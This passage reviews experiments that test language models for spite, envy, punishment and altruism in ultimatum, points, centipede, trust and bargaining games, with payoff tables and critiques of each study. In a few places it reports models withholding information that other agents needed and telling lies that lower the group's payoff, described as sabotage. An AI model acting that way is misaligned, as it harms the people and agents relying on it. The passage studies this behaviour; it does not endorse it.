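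Sadness does not seem to make the models spiteful. The models that reasoned before answering also gave more as dictators when sad, whereas a spiteful dictator would give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's function can produce both changes if sadness raises both envy (aversion to having less than the other player) and guilt (aversion to having more).

The models may also have been reproducing descriptions of sad people from their training data. Tak and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum results are so consistent because training data includes many studies of the game, including its emotional effects. Their other tasks show how literally a model can take an emotional prompt. When the prompt included even mild fear, Qwen3-4B never chose a gamble over a certain payment. In one example of its reasoning, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then rejects it because the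 user wants it to show fear.

Changing the model's internal calculations avoids an explicit instruction, and in several tasks it produced smaller and more gradual shifts. But the vector may represent the idea of how a sad person behaves, in which case the model is still acting out a role. Either way, the experiment shows that a model's rejection rate can change while the payoffs stay the same. Researchers who estimate envy or spite from ultimatum rejections therefore have to report the emotional content of the prompt along with the model and the offers.

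## Spite, envy and costly punishment in AI agents

A responder may reject an ultimatum offer out of spite, out of envy of the proposer's larger share or to punish unfairness. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the GPT, Qwen and Llama models were willing to accept less than human responders, and DeepSeek was the only exception. But a low rejection rate doesn't rule out mild spite, because a responder who puts a linear weight of −0.1 on the proposer's payoff rejects only offers below about 9% of the pie.

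### Tests that separate the motives

Strictly defined, spite is a negative weight that an agent places on another player's payoff even when that player has done nothing wrong, is no better off than the agent, and cannot respond. Changing these conditions one at a time separates spite from other reasons for doing harm.

| Situation | Spite | Envy | Retaliation | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other player has done nothing | Harms | Harms only if behind | Does not harm | Might harm as a warning |
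| The agent is already ahead | Harms | Does not harm | Harms if provoked | Harms if it expects to gain later |
| Nobody will find out or respond | Harms | Harms only if behind | Harms if provoked | Does not harm |

Varying how much an agent must pay to harm another player shows how strong its motive to harm is. An agent that destroys as much of the other player's money when each dollar destroyed costs it 90 cents as when it costs 10 cents is probably following a rule or ignoring the payoffs. Harm that costs the agent nothing is weak evidence of the motive, because an agent that doesn't care about the other player may also cause it.

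Concern for rank is harder to separate from spite. An agent that values its lead over the other player, whether it is ahead or behind, makes the same choices as one that puts a negative linear weight on the other player's payoff. The same is true of an envious responder in the ultimatum game. An agent that only wants to come first differs from these because it has no reason to give up some of its own payoff to harm the other player when the ranking would stay the same.

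Economists use money-burning games, in which players can pay to destroy someone else's earnings, to look for spite in people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), a decider has 40 tokens, the target has a bonus of 100, and each token the decider spends destroys five of the target's. Counting only these tokens, an envious decider with no wish to get ahead would spend at most 15, the point at which both players have 25. A spiteful decider whose weight on the target's earnings, b, is below −0.2 would spend 20 and leave the target with nothing. However, the experiment was designed to study resentment towards people who use language models, and the targets could earn their bonus by looking up a model's estimate.

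No published experiment appears to have had AI agents make the decisions in a money-burning game. The closest evidence comes from games in which agents choose between pairs of scores or pay to punish.

### Giving up points to hold back a rival

*neuralFOMO* (Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) looked for envy-like preferences in GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model. The prompt tells the model that researchers are scoring it out of 100 and that its choice will also affect another model's score. The model picks one of four options. It is then told that the rival is ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and may switch. Finally, it is told which option the rival supposedly chose and may switch again. The study used three different sets of four options, each in 896 conversations.

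The table gives the model's own points first and the rival's second.

| Option | "Constant gap" menu | "Increasing gap" menu | "Decreasing gap" menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

A selfish model chooses A. If it chooses B instead, it gives up one point and the rival loses five to eight, which puts the model ahead. Envy, spite and a wish to come first can all explain that choice. Choices of C or D are more informative, because B already gives the model a lead and it must give up many points to harm the rival further. On the increasing-gap menu, a model prefers C to B only if its linear weight is below −0.67. On the other two menus, the model loses as many points as the rival when it moves from B to C.

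Pungalia and colleagues report average scores rather than how often each model chose each option, but the frequency is clear in two cases. On the constant-gap menu, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn against every rival, giving up one point each time to lower the rival's score by five. Pungalia and colleagues call these two models rigid competitors and Mistral Small cooperative, although Mistral Small consistently chose the same option for similar reasons. Grok 3 mini kept choosing A on the decreasing-gap menu, even though that gave the rival nine points and Grok only five.

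Pungalia and colleagues describe one of their scores as a measure of self-interest, but its formula counts the points a model gives up, so the score rises as the model earns less. Their finding that "self-interest" increases from the first menu to the third therefore means that the models gave up more of their own points.

Llama 4 Maverick made the most destructive choices. On the increasing-gap menu it started with B, moved to C when it was behind, and ended with D. It also ended with D on the decreasing-gap menu, which is hard to explain even as spite. Compared with B, D costs the model seven points, takes five from the rival and cuts the model's lead from three points to one. Preferring D to C there requires a weight below −2, which means being willing to lose two points to take one from the rival. Maverick's stated reason was that the rival would lose more points than it would. That is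 true within option D, but it leaves out how much better both models would do under B.

Pungalia and colleagues single out an exchange with Qwen 3 30B as an example of spite. On the constant-gap menu, the model first chose A. After the rival made an aggressive move, it switched to C, which lowered its own payoff from 5 points to 1 and the rival's from 7 to −1. Its stated aim was "a more balanced score". The switch could be retaliation for the rival's move.

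C is also an odd choice for a retaliating model, because B gives the same two-point lead and leaves both models with three more points. A model with a linear weight above −1 on the other model's points would prefer B to C, and one with a weight below −1 would prefer D, so no linear weight makes C the best option. The wording of the prompt may explain the choice. In the version printed in the appendix, the other model "loses -1 points" under option C. Read literally, this means it gains one point, so C would give each model one point and would be the correct choice for a model aiming for a balanced score.

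Another example contains an arithmetic mistake. DeepSeek chose D on the decreasing-gap menu on the grounds that this would leave the rival only one point ahead. But by its own figures, DeepSeek would score −3 and the rival −4, which puts DeepSeek one point ahead.

The prompt also encourages competition by presenting the points as part of an evaluation of language models. A model may reasonably infer that a good score is one higher than its rival's. Researchers could separate this inference from envy or spite by describing the same payoffs as money or as points that nobody will compare.

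In a second experiment, the models rated their own envy after reading stories about unfair treatment at work. The prompts told them to acknowledge negative emotions and not deny experiencing them. The ratings did not match the models' choices in the points game. Llama 4 Maverick came across as the most collaborative model in the workplace stories, while Grok 3 mini gave itself some of the highest envy ratings despite ignoring its rival's score in the game. Self-reported envy is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model with a costly choice.

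### Paying to punish an unfair division

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied punishment by an observer who has lost nothing. A dictator divides 30 points with another player, who has to accept. The observer has 10 points and can pay a price, set each round at between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero without changing the other player's share. Each observer makes 60 decisions, one for each combination of six divisions, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten prices. The players are new each time, so the observer gains nothing by deterring them.

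The researchers compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model 1,017 times in June and July 2025, using prompts that copied the human participants' age, gender and psychological test scores.

The coefficients that Liu and colleagues report imply that the odds of a person punishing rose by about 80% for each point that moved from the other player to the dictator, and fell by about a quarter for each extra point that punishment cost. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule, with punishment rates that jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high up to 20:10. Most models responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

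At average levels of unfairness and cost, the odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The two figures given for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent, but both imply more punishment than in people. If people punished in 30% of cases, for example, o3-mini would punish in about 83% and DeepSeek-R1 in about 95%.

These high rates are not good evidence of spite, because the models mainly punished unequal splits. The equal split serves as a control, since a spiteful observer would punish it too. When punishment is free, any negative weight on the dictator's payoff is reason enough to cancel the dictator's 15 points, and at a cost of 9 points, a weight below −0.6 is enough. Envy of the dictator does not fit this pattern well either. The observer has only 10 points, so the dictator is ahead even after an equal split, and an observer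 who disliked being behind but did not mind being ahead would punish an equal split when it was free to do so.

Punishment also does not make the two players more equal. After a 16:14 split, it widens the gap from two points to 14, and after a 20:10 split, it leaves the gap at 10. The models therefore seem to have punished dictators for departing from an equal split. People may have punished for the same reason, but they were more willing to leave a small departure unpunished when punishing it meant giving up many points.

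Part of the gap between models and people comes from asking the observer, before each choice, to rate how positive or negative its emotions were and how intense. In a second study, Liu and colleagues compared these results with rounds that left out the question. Asking it roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. The factor by which it raised the odds was about 3 times as large for DeepSeek-R1 as for people, 6 times as large for DeepSeek-V3 and more than 80 times as large for GPT-3.5, while o3-mini did not differ from people.

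Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that the question implies the division is supposed to be upsetting, and the model then imitates how upset people behave in its training data. The same doubt applies to the mood experiments by Tak and colleagues.

Personas can also supply a motive for punishment. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) includes a case in which DeepSeek-V3 pays $5 to punish someone who kept $18 out of $30. The model's explanation cites the "high moral identity" of the person it is playing. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' emotions and choices matched people's less closely without personas.

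Comparing how models punish as victims and as observers can test whether they retaliate for personal losses. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) let models give up 6 points to remove 30 from a player who had failed to cooperate. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials when someone else was the victim but in only 13 when it was the victim itself. If it put a fixed negative weight on the other player's payoff, it should have punished in both roles or in neither, and if it wanted revenge, it should have punished more as the victim. The result looks more like a rule about defending others. This pattern does not hold for every model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both roles, and the reasoning versions of the models tested punished less as victims.

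### Harm without provocation

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports the behaviour that comes closest to strict spite. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model play a public goods game in which each has 20 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. After seeing the contributions, a player can pay one token to remove three from another player, who will not find out who did it.

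In the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models (sizes in billions of parameters), players who contributed more received more punishment, by 0.62, 0.54 and 0.41 points per token contributed. The figure was close to zero for the 3B model and −0.25 for the 32B model, which mainly punished low contributors. In experiments, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that people also punish generous players, more in some societies than in others.

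Envy cannot explain why a player punishes someone more generous than itself. All four players receive the same amount from the pot, so those who put in the most have earned the least. The punisher therefore pays to harm a player who is behind and whose contribution raised the punisher's own earnings. The pattern also appeared in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

But spite does not predict the slope, because a player with a linear weight below −1/3 would gain by taking tokens from every other player, whatever they had contributed. The models may instead have misunderstood the task. The prompt lists each player's tokens and asks for a number of punishment points for each, so a weak model might simply assign larger numbers to players with larger contributions, or treat the points as a reward. Teo tried four descriptions of the same payoffs, such as "punish", "deduct"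 and "assign points", and does not attribute the choice of targets to the wording, but the slope was unstable across descriptions. Researchers could check for confusion by letting the same points add tokens instead of removing them. If a model assigned the same numbers in both versions, its choices would not be evidence of spite.

Language models sometimes harm others even when the prompt tells them to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models exchanged information that other agents needed for their tasks. The prompts told the models to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing, yet some withheld useful information. The paper describes this as sabotage. Because the models neither gained nor lost by withholding information, they could also have done so out of indifference or because they lost track of requests.

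Sabotage that lowers the saboteur's own payoff would be better evidence of spite, but it can be accidental too. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has a separate category for lies that lower both the liar's payoff and the group's total. A spiteful agent might tell such a lie, but so might a selfish agent that miscalculated.

None of these experiments clearly shows spite in the strict sense. The most consistent evidence is that models punish unfair divisions, while many choices in the points game fit a concern for rank. Llama 4 Maverick's most destructive choices and the small Qwen models' punishment of generous players could be spite, but in both cases, the payoffs suggest that the model may have misunderstood the game.

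A money-burning game could do much to show whether a model is spiteful. A researcher could give the model $100 and a stranger $60 by lottery, then let the model pay 5, 20 or 50 cents for each dollar of the stranger's money it destroys. The stranger would never learn why the money had gone. In some runs the model could pay the same amounts to increase the stranger's money, and in others it could pay for no effect, which would measure careless choices. Spite would be the most plausible explanation if the model paid to destroy money much more often than it paid for no effect, and did so less as the price rose. Researchers could compare the result with Levine's prediction that at least a fifth of people would pay to destroy money if the price were low enough, though that figure is probably too high.

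## Taking and passing in the centipede game

The centipede game is a poor test for spite, because spiteful and selfish players both tend to take early. It is a better test for altruism, since at some points a player can pass only by giving up money. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play two versions of the game. They compared the models' play with human data from an experiment in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026).

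### The same game with two endings

Player A moves at nodes 1, 3 and 5, and player B at nodes 2, 4 and 6. The pile starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever takes gets 75% of it. If nobody takes, each player gets zero in one version and 140 in the other.

| Node | Mover | Taker gets | Other gets | A selfish mover passes if the chance of a pass at the next node is above | Weight b needed to pass if the other player will take next |
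|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 | 14% | 0.20 |
| 2 | B | 60 | 20 | 33% | 0.43 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 | 45% | 0.56 |
| 4 | B | 120 | 40 | 54% | 0.64 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 | never passes | 0.69 |
| 6 | B | 180 | 60 | never passes | no next move |

The fifth column assumes that the mover will take at their next turn.

If both players are selfish, B takes 180 at node 6, because passing would give him either 0 or 140. A therefore takes 150 at node 5 instead of getting 60, B takes 120 at node 4 instead of 50, and so on back to node 1, where A takes 30 instead of 20. The solution is the same in both versions, and the players get 40 points in total.

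Now suppose that B puts a linear weight of 0.6 on A's payoff. With the equal ending, taking at node 6 is worth 180 + 0.6 × 60 = 216 to him and passing is worth 140 + 0.6 × 140 = 224, so he passes. At a weight of 0.4 he would take, because taking is worth 204 and passing 196. He is indifferent at a weight of 0.5. With the zero ending he takes at either weight, because passing gives both players nothing.

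If both players have a weight of 0.6 and know it, they pass all the way to the equal split. In the zero version, the same two players stop at node 4, where B takes 120. An altruist should therefore play the two versions differently, while a selfish player who expects a selfish opponent should play both the same way.

Nodes 5 and 6 are the most informative. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, a selfish player could pass at any move but the last if she thought the other player might pass too. Here, a selfish player A always takes at node 5, because even the equal split would give her only 140.

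### How people played

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their participants online in June and July 2025. The zero version had 164 players and the equal version had 162. Everyone played twice, with a different partner each time. Only one round counted for payment, at a penny per point.

With the zero ending, most of the passing could have been selfish. The share of movers who took rose from about 20% at node 1 to 32%, 48% and 57% at the next three nodes. By the thresholds in the table, a selfish player who knew these rates would have passed once and taken at their next turn. The largest group of participants, about 28%, passed exactly once in both rounds.

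With the equal ending, the take rate stayed near 20% throughout, and about a quarter of games reached the equal split. Selfishness cannot explain the later passes. About 73% of the As who reached node 5 passed, as did 89% of the Bs who reached node 6. Each B who passed gave up 40 points so that A would get 80 more. These players were a select group, because many of those inclined to take had already done so. Even so, the altruists in Levine's model, with a weight of 0.29, would have taken at node 6. A player who dislikes being ahead passes there if the guilt weight β is above one third, so a liking for equal payoffs explains these choices more easily.

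Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues explain the results with a single linear weight for the whole population and five patterns of noisy play, which spread by imitation when they do well. The best-fitting weight was 0.1 for the zero version and 0.4 for the equal version. If the weight were a stable trait, two groups recruited in the same way should have had similar weights. The 0.4 probably includes some preference for the equal split itself.

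Participants also completed the social value orientation (SVO) task before the game. Games ended at node 3.43 on average when both players had prosocial scores, and at node 2.92 when neither did. Consistent with this, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) concluded in an earlier review of the human experiments that regard for others was the most powerful explanation for cooperation. *Reasons for Cooperating in Repeated Interactions* attributes cooperation more specifically to a wish to maximise the players' joint payoff, and finds no evidence that players reciprocate each other's passes within a game.

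### What eight models did by default

Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B. The prompt listed all the payoffs and asked for one letter, X to take or Y to pass. They asked about each node separately, telling the model that both players had passed until then. The human participants played move by move against a partner, so some of the difference between models and people may come from this difference in method.

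The researchers read the probabilities of the possible first tokens instead of sampling replies. They then rescaled the probabilities of X and Y to add up to one. If X had a probability of 60% and Y 20%, the take rate would be 75%.

In half the prompts, the model was told that it was a participant and should choose what it preferred, and in the other half that it was an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Most models' answers changed little between these two roles or between the two endings.

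GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 took with near certainty at most nodes, and GPT-5.4 did so from node 3 onwards. GPT-5.1 instead passed at every node with the equal ending, and with the zero ending its take rate rose sharply only in the second half of the game. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 less than six months after GPT-5.1. Saponara, Abels and colleagues suggest that the company may have corrected a tendency to please users between the two releases, but they do not test this.

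GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.3 were harder to interpret. Both took less often at node 4 than at the nodes around it, and with the equal ending they also took less often at node 6. Altruism with a fixed weight does not produce the dip at node 4. If A will take at node 5, B needs a weight above 0.64 to pass at node 4, and a player with that weight should also have passed as A at node 3. A model that mistook A's payoffs for its own would behave more like these two models. At node 4 it would compare 40 with a possible 150 and pass. At node 6 it would compare 60 with 140 and pass with the equal ending, but compare 60 with 0 and take with the zero ending.

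GPT-5.4 Mini's results on the comprehension test make that kind of mistake plausible. The models answered the same questions that people had to answer correctly before they could play. Most models had an overall success probability above 97%, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 9B had one below 23%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano almost always failed a question about how many points B receives if he passes at node 2 and A then takes. B needs that number to decide what to do at node 2. Llama 3.3 did not fail the test, so misreading is a less convincing explanation for its dips.

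Saponara, Abels and colleagues kept the three models because a model that misunderstands the game might still respond sensibly to other information. That is reasonable for studying how instructions change play, but inferences about preferences should exclude them. The excluded models include two of the three that took almost everywhere, which leaves Gemma 4 as the clearest example of selfish play. Abels and colleagues had also estimated its altruism in social dilemmas as close to zero.

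### Playing as a person with a known score

In the second part of the study, the researchers gave each model a real participant's SVO answers. In the prompt, they listed the six allocation choices, told the model that it had made them (or, in the prediction version, that the participant had), gave the resulting score and label, and said that the model must act accordingly. They ran the game with each of the 56 different sets of answers in the human sample and averaged the take rates, giving more weight to the more common sets.

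They describe this use of SVO as new in strategic interactions, but *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had already given language models an explanation of SVO and an angle to represent in a game called Port of Mars. Players with selfish angles were far more likely than prosocial players to ask for more resources than they offered. Pulford, Krockow and colleagues (2016) induced different orientations in human players to see whether ordinary centipede play resembles individualistic play.

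The instructions changed the models' play in the expected direction. Saponara, Abels and colleagues fitted a logistic curve at each node to the pooled answers of all eight models. The table shows take rates calculated from those curves for two scores that are common among people: 8 degrees, at the edge of consistent selfishness, and 37 degrees, close to the score of someone who wants equal payoffs. The rates for people come from the endings that Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues estimated over both rounds.

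| Node | Zero ending: people | Models at 8° | Models at 37° | Equal ending: people | Models at 8° | Models at 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 14% | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 55% | 36% | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 48% | 74% | 50% | 19% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 57% | 64% | 58% | 20% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 85% | 76% | 27% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 88% | 90% | 93% | 11% | 54% | 33% |

A higher score made taking less likely at every node except node 6 of the zero version, where it made taking slightly more likely. Passing at that node leaves both players with nothing, so a player who cares about the other should take. A model that had only linked "prosocial" with the letter for passing would have been less likely to take there too.

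Other entries fit less well. At node 6 of the equal version, a nearly selfish player should take 180 over 140, yet the models with a score of 8 degrees took only 54% of the time, compared with 75% at node 5. The score may also affect the models more than it affects people. The curves imply that raising both players' scores from 8 to 37 degrees moves the average ending from about node 2.2 to 2.8 in the zero version and from 2.3 to 3.5 in the equal version. Among people, the average differed by about half a node between pairs with no prosocial players and pairs with two. This comparison is rough because the human groups contain a range of scores.

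The prompt also includes the person's choices, their score and a label such as "prosocial", so it is hard to know which of these the models responded to. The label alone might be enough to change the answers. Leaving out the score and the label would show whether a model can infer a person's regard for others from their allocations.

### How close the match was

The researchers measured error as the average gap, over the six nodes, between a model's take rate and the rate for people. With the zero ending, the models' mean error fell from 0.32 by default to 0.24 with the SVO profiles. With the equal ending, it fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The average reduction per model was 25% with the zero ending and 36% with the equal ending, and the largest was about 70%. The lowest error was about 0.1 with each ending. Qwen 3.5 27B achieved it with the zero ending when predicting a participant's choice, and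 GPT-5.4 Mini achieved it with the equal ending when acting as a participant.

In the zero version, a player who tossed a coin at every node matched people better than every model except Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini, even after the models had received the profiles. In the equal version, five of the eight models beat the coin. Based on the rates in the table, the coin's error is about 0.17 in the zero version and 0.29 in the equal version. A player who always takes would have errors of about 0.49 and 0.79. Choosing at random would therefore cut that player's error by nearly two-thirds in either version, without any information about anyone's preferences.

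Much of the improvement may have come from this kind of mixing. By default, most models chose the same move almost every time. Averaging over 56 profiles pulls the take rates away from 0% and 100%, which usually brings them closer to the human rates. The curves above show that the models also responded to the profiles' content, but the reductions in error do not measure how much that contributed.

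The error score can also be low when play is very different from people's. A player who always passes in the equal version, as GPT-5.1 did by default, would have an error of about 0.21, lower than the average for the models with SVO profiles. But two such players would reach the equal split every time, while only a quarter of human pairs did.

Another problem is that the study averages the profiles before play, which removes the link between a person's early and late choices. That link probably helps produce the two peaks in the human results for the equal version. Suppose half of all players always take and half always pass. If they meet at random, half the games end at node 1, a quarter end at node 2, and in the remaining quarter nobody takes. But the average take rate is 50% at every node. Multiplying those averages through the game, as Saponara, Abels and colleagues do, would predict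 that fewer than 2% of games get past node 6. The human take rates, in contrast, include only people still in the game at each node. Drawing one profile for each player and following the pair through the game would avoid this mismatch.

Fewer than ten human games per round reached node 6 in the zero version, so the human rate at that node is very uncertain, but it counts as much as the rates at the other nodes. People also changed their play between rounds. In the equal version, 30% of their games ended at node 1 in the first round and 15% in the second. The models, by contrast, were told they were playing once and never saw a result.

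All eight models answered without reasoning first, because the study included only models whose reasoning could be switched off and whose token probabilities were available. A model that reasoned first might take earlier if it followed backward induction, or pass more often if it considered how people behave.

### Asking models for their own scores

Researchers have given the SVO task to language models since at least 2023, when *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* used it to compare models against target values. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the results have mostly been prosocial.

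Saponara, Abels and colleagues found that the scores depend on what the model is asked to do and on the order of the options. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and as prosocial when it predicted a participant's choice. Reversing the nine options lowered the scores of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised GPT-5.4's. Averaged over all models, scores were higher for predictions and lower with the reversed order.

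These scores also had no detectable relation to how the models played the centipede game by default, though with only eight models, a moderate relation would be easy to miss. Even so, a researcher could not use a model's SVO score to predict whether it will pass. The researchers conclude that the profiles are useful because models can translate a described preference into moves, and that they can do this without having a stable preference of their own.

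### Belief or regard for the other player

Most passes in the game could come from either regard for the other player or an expectation that the other player will pass too. But a selfish player who understands the payoffs would never pass at nodes 5 and 6 of the equal version, as GPT-5.1 did, and GPT-5.1 was not among the models that failed the comprehension test. Taken at face value, its choice at node 6 implies a linear weight above 0.5 or a guilt weight above one third. However, it played much the same way when predicting what a participant would do, so it may have been giving its idea of how people play, or following a general rule that cooperation is the good answer in such games.

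Few other experiments have AI agents play the centipede game. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) includes a six-turn version for reinforcement-learning agents, whose play depends on the rewards they learn from. Researchers have studied the trust game more, and it raises the same question in two moves. In the version that *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes, a sender and a receiver start with $10 each. The sender can transfer any part of hers, the amount typically triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing. If she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount, she has a selfish reason to send money.

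Removing the receiver's move turns the trust game into a dictator game in which the receiver gets three dollars for each dollar sent. A sender who gives anything then either cares about the receiver or has made a mistake, and one who values each dollar the receiver gets at more than a third of a dollar of their own would send everything. The simulated agents in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) sent notably more in the trust game than in a dictator game, so at least part of their sending seems to have been strategic.

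*Social Priors* (2026) reports the same comparison for models that the researchers had made prosocial or antisocial. With no record of the other player's past behaviour, the prosocial models expected more money back than the antisocial ones. They also sent more to unfamiliar people and to users of AI assistants. They may therefore have been more generous in the trust game because they expected more back. When nothing could be returned, they still gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant, but the antisocial models' gifts varied considerably between random seeds, so the difference is less certain.

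A good enough record could outweigh these dispositions. When a device, one type of counterpart, had a record of ten fair exchanges, the prosocial models sent it $8.90 and the antisocial models sent it $9.00. After three exploitative exchanges, both kinds of model sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial models sent $4.30. More evidence of exploitation should not make a player more trusting, so the prosocial models either gave without expecting a return or misread the longer record.

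Beliefs can also be measured directly. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how much money 20 models expect receivers to return. A model's expectations helped predict how much it returned when it was the receiver. If the same holds in the centipede game, models that expect others to pass will also tend to pass, and the two explanations will be hard to separate by comparing models.

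The last node of the equal version offers a way around this because it is a dictator game, in which B chooses between 180 for himself with 60 for A, and 140 each, and nobody moves afterwards. A researcher could give GPT-5.1 this choice with no earlier moves. If it still chose 140 each, neither optimism nor gratitude for A's passes could explain the choice. Replacing the equal split with 140 for B and 240 for A would separate a wish to help from a liking for equality. An altruist with a weight above 0.5 would like this split even more than 140 each, while an inequality-averse player would like it less, because B would end up 100 points behind.

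## AI agents and humans in the same bargaining games

Researchers often compare AI agents with human results from a separate experiment that used somewhat different procedures, as Saponara, Abels and colleagues did for the centipede game. Giving people and AI agents the same game with the same payoffs avoids this problem. The agents may differ from people in how much they give on average, how much individuals vary, or how they respond to who the opponent is. When people and AI agents play each other, researchers can also measure how people treat an AI.

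### A trading game for people and software

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built Bayesian program play the same trading game. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and every player starts with 10 chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. The other two players answer at the same time, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. A player's surplus is the increase in the value of their chips.

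Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20, Ben values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If Ann gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2.00. If he gives her eight green chips for the same five blue ones, she gains $3.00 and he gains $0.50. The total gain is $3.50 in both trades because green chips are worth the same to both players.

The human participants played 144 games and received their surplus from one of their two games as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, of Gemini 1.5 Pro (both released in May 2024) or of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over the other players' values and updates it after every acceptance or rejection. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself on that turn and accepts any trade that benefits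 it, so its weight on the other players' payoffs is zero by design.

Qian and colleagues measured each group's total surplus as a share of the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. The Bayesian groups reached 74% to 80% of this maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%.

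The proposals behind these similar totals were quite different. People usually proposed trades that would benefit them and tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models proposed trades that gained them little and more often lost them money, sometimes offering five chips for one. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other Bayesian agents often refused.

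The similar totals aren't evidence of similar generosity. The example of Ann and Ben shows that the total depends on who ends up with the blue chips, and that generosity affects only the price. The groups with the highest totals were made up of the only agents known to be selfish. Playing against copies also hides what an agent loses by being generous, since an agent that gives away too much as a proposer gets it back when the others propose.

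The number of chips is a poor measure of fairness, too, because a player proposing a five-for-five swap cannot see what the chips are worth to the other player. Proposals that would lose the language models money are better evidence of altruism. A player who values blue chips at $0.60 and trades them one for one for green chips worth $0.50 loses $0.10 on each. A self-interested buyer who accepts values blue chips at more than $0.50, and at $0.75 on average, so the buyer gains about $0.25. An altruist would propose this trade only with a linear weight above 0.4, which is more than Levine estimated for his altruists. Mistakes are at least as plausible an explanation as altruism. Two newer models that Qian and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades.

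An agent can also leave money to others by accepting a trade too soon. In one game, a player accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten for ten, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues found that language models often missed better trades in this way, a pattern that impatience is enough to explain.

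High acceptance rates among the models might come from generous proposals or from undemanding responders, and games between identical agents cannot distinguish the two explanations. Qian and colleagues never mixed people with AI agents. They suspect that people would bargain harder if they recognised that their opponent tended to make concessions. An experiment in Osaka partly tested this idea.

### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

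In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of an alternating-offer game in March 2026. Two players divide 100 points in up to three stages. The first player proposes in stages one and three, and the second in stage two. Each stage of delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

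In stage three, a selfish first player would keep all 100 points, which by then are worth 36 to her. In stage two, the second player therefore has to offer her 60 points, also worth 36 to her, and keeps 40, worth 16 to him. So in stage one she offers him 16 points.

One group of 26 people played each other. Another 26 played GPT-5.4, knowing that its points would not count towards anybody's payment. The last 26 also played GPT-5.4, but each had a 50% chance of being paid based on the points an AI agent had earned in the same role against someone else. Refusing an offer from the AI could therefore cost another participant money, but the researchers did not point this out. They told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings.

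| | Against people | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4 earning for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games that ended without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
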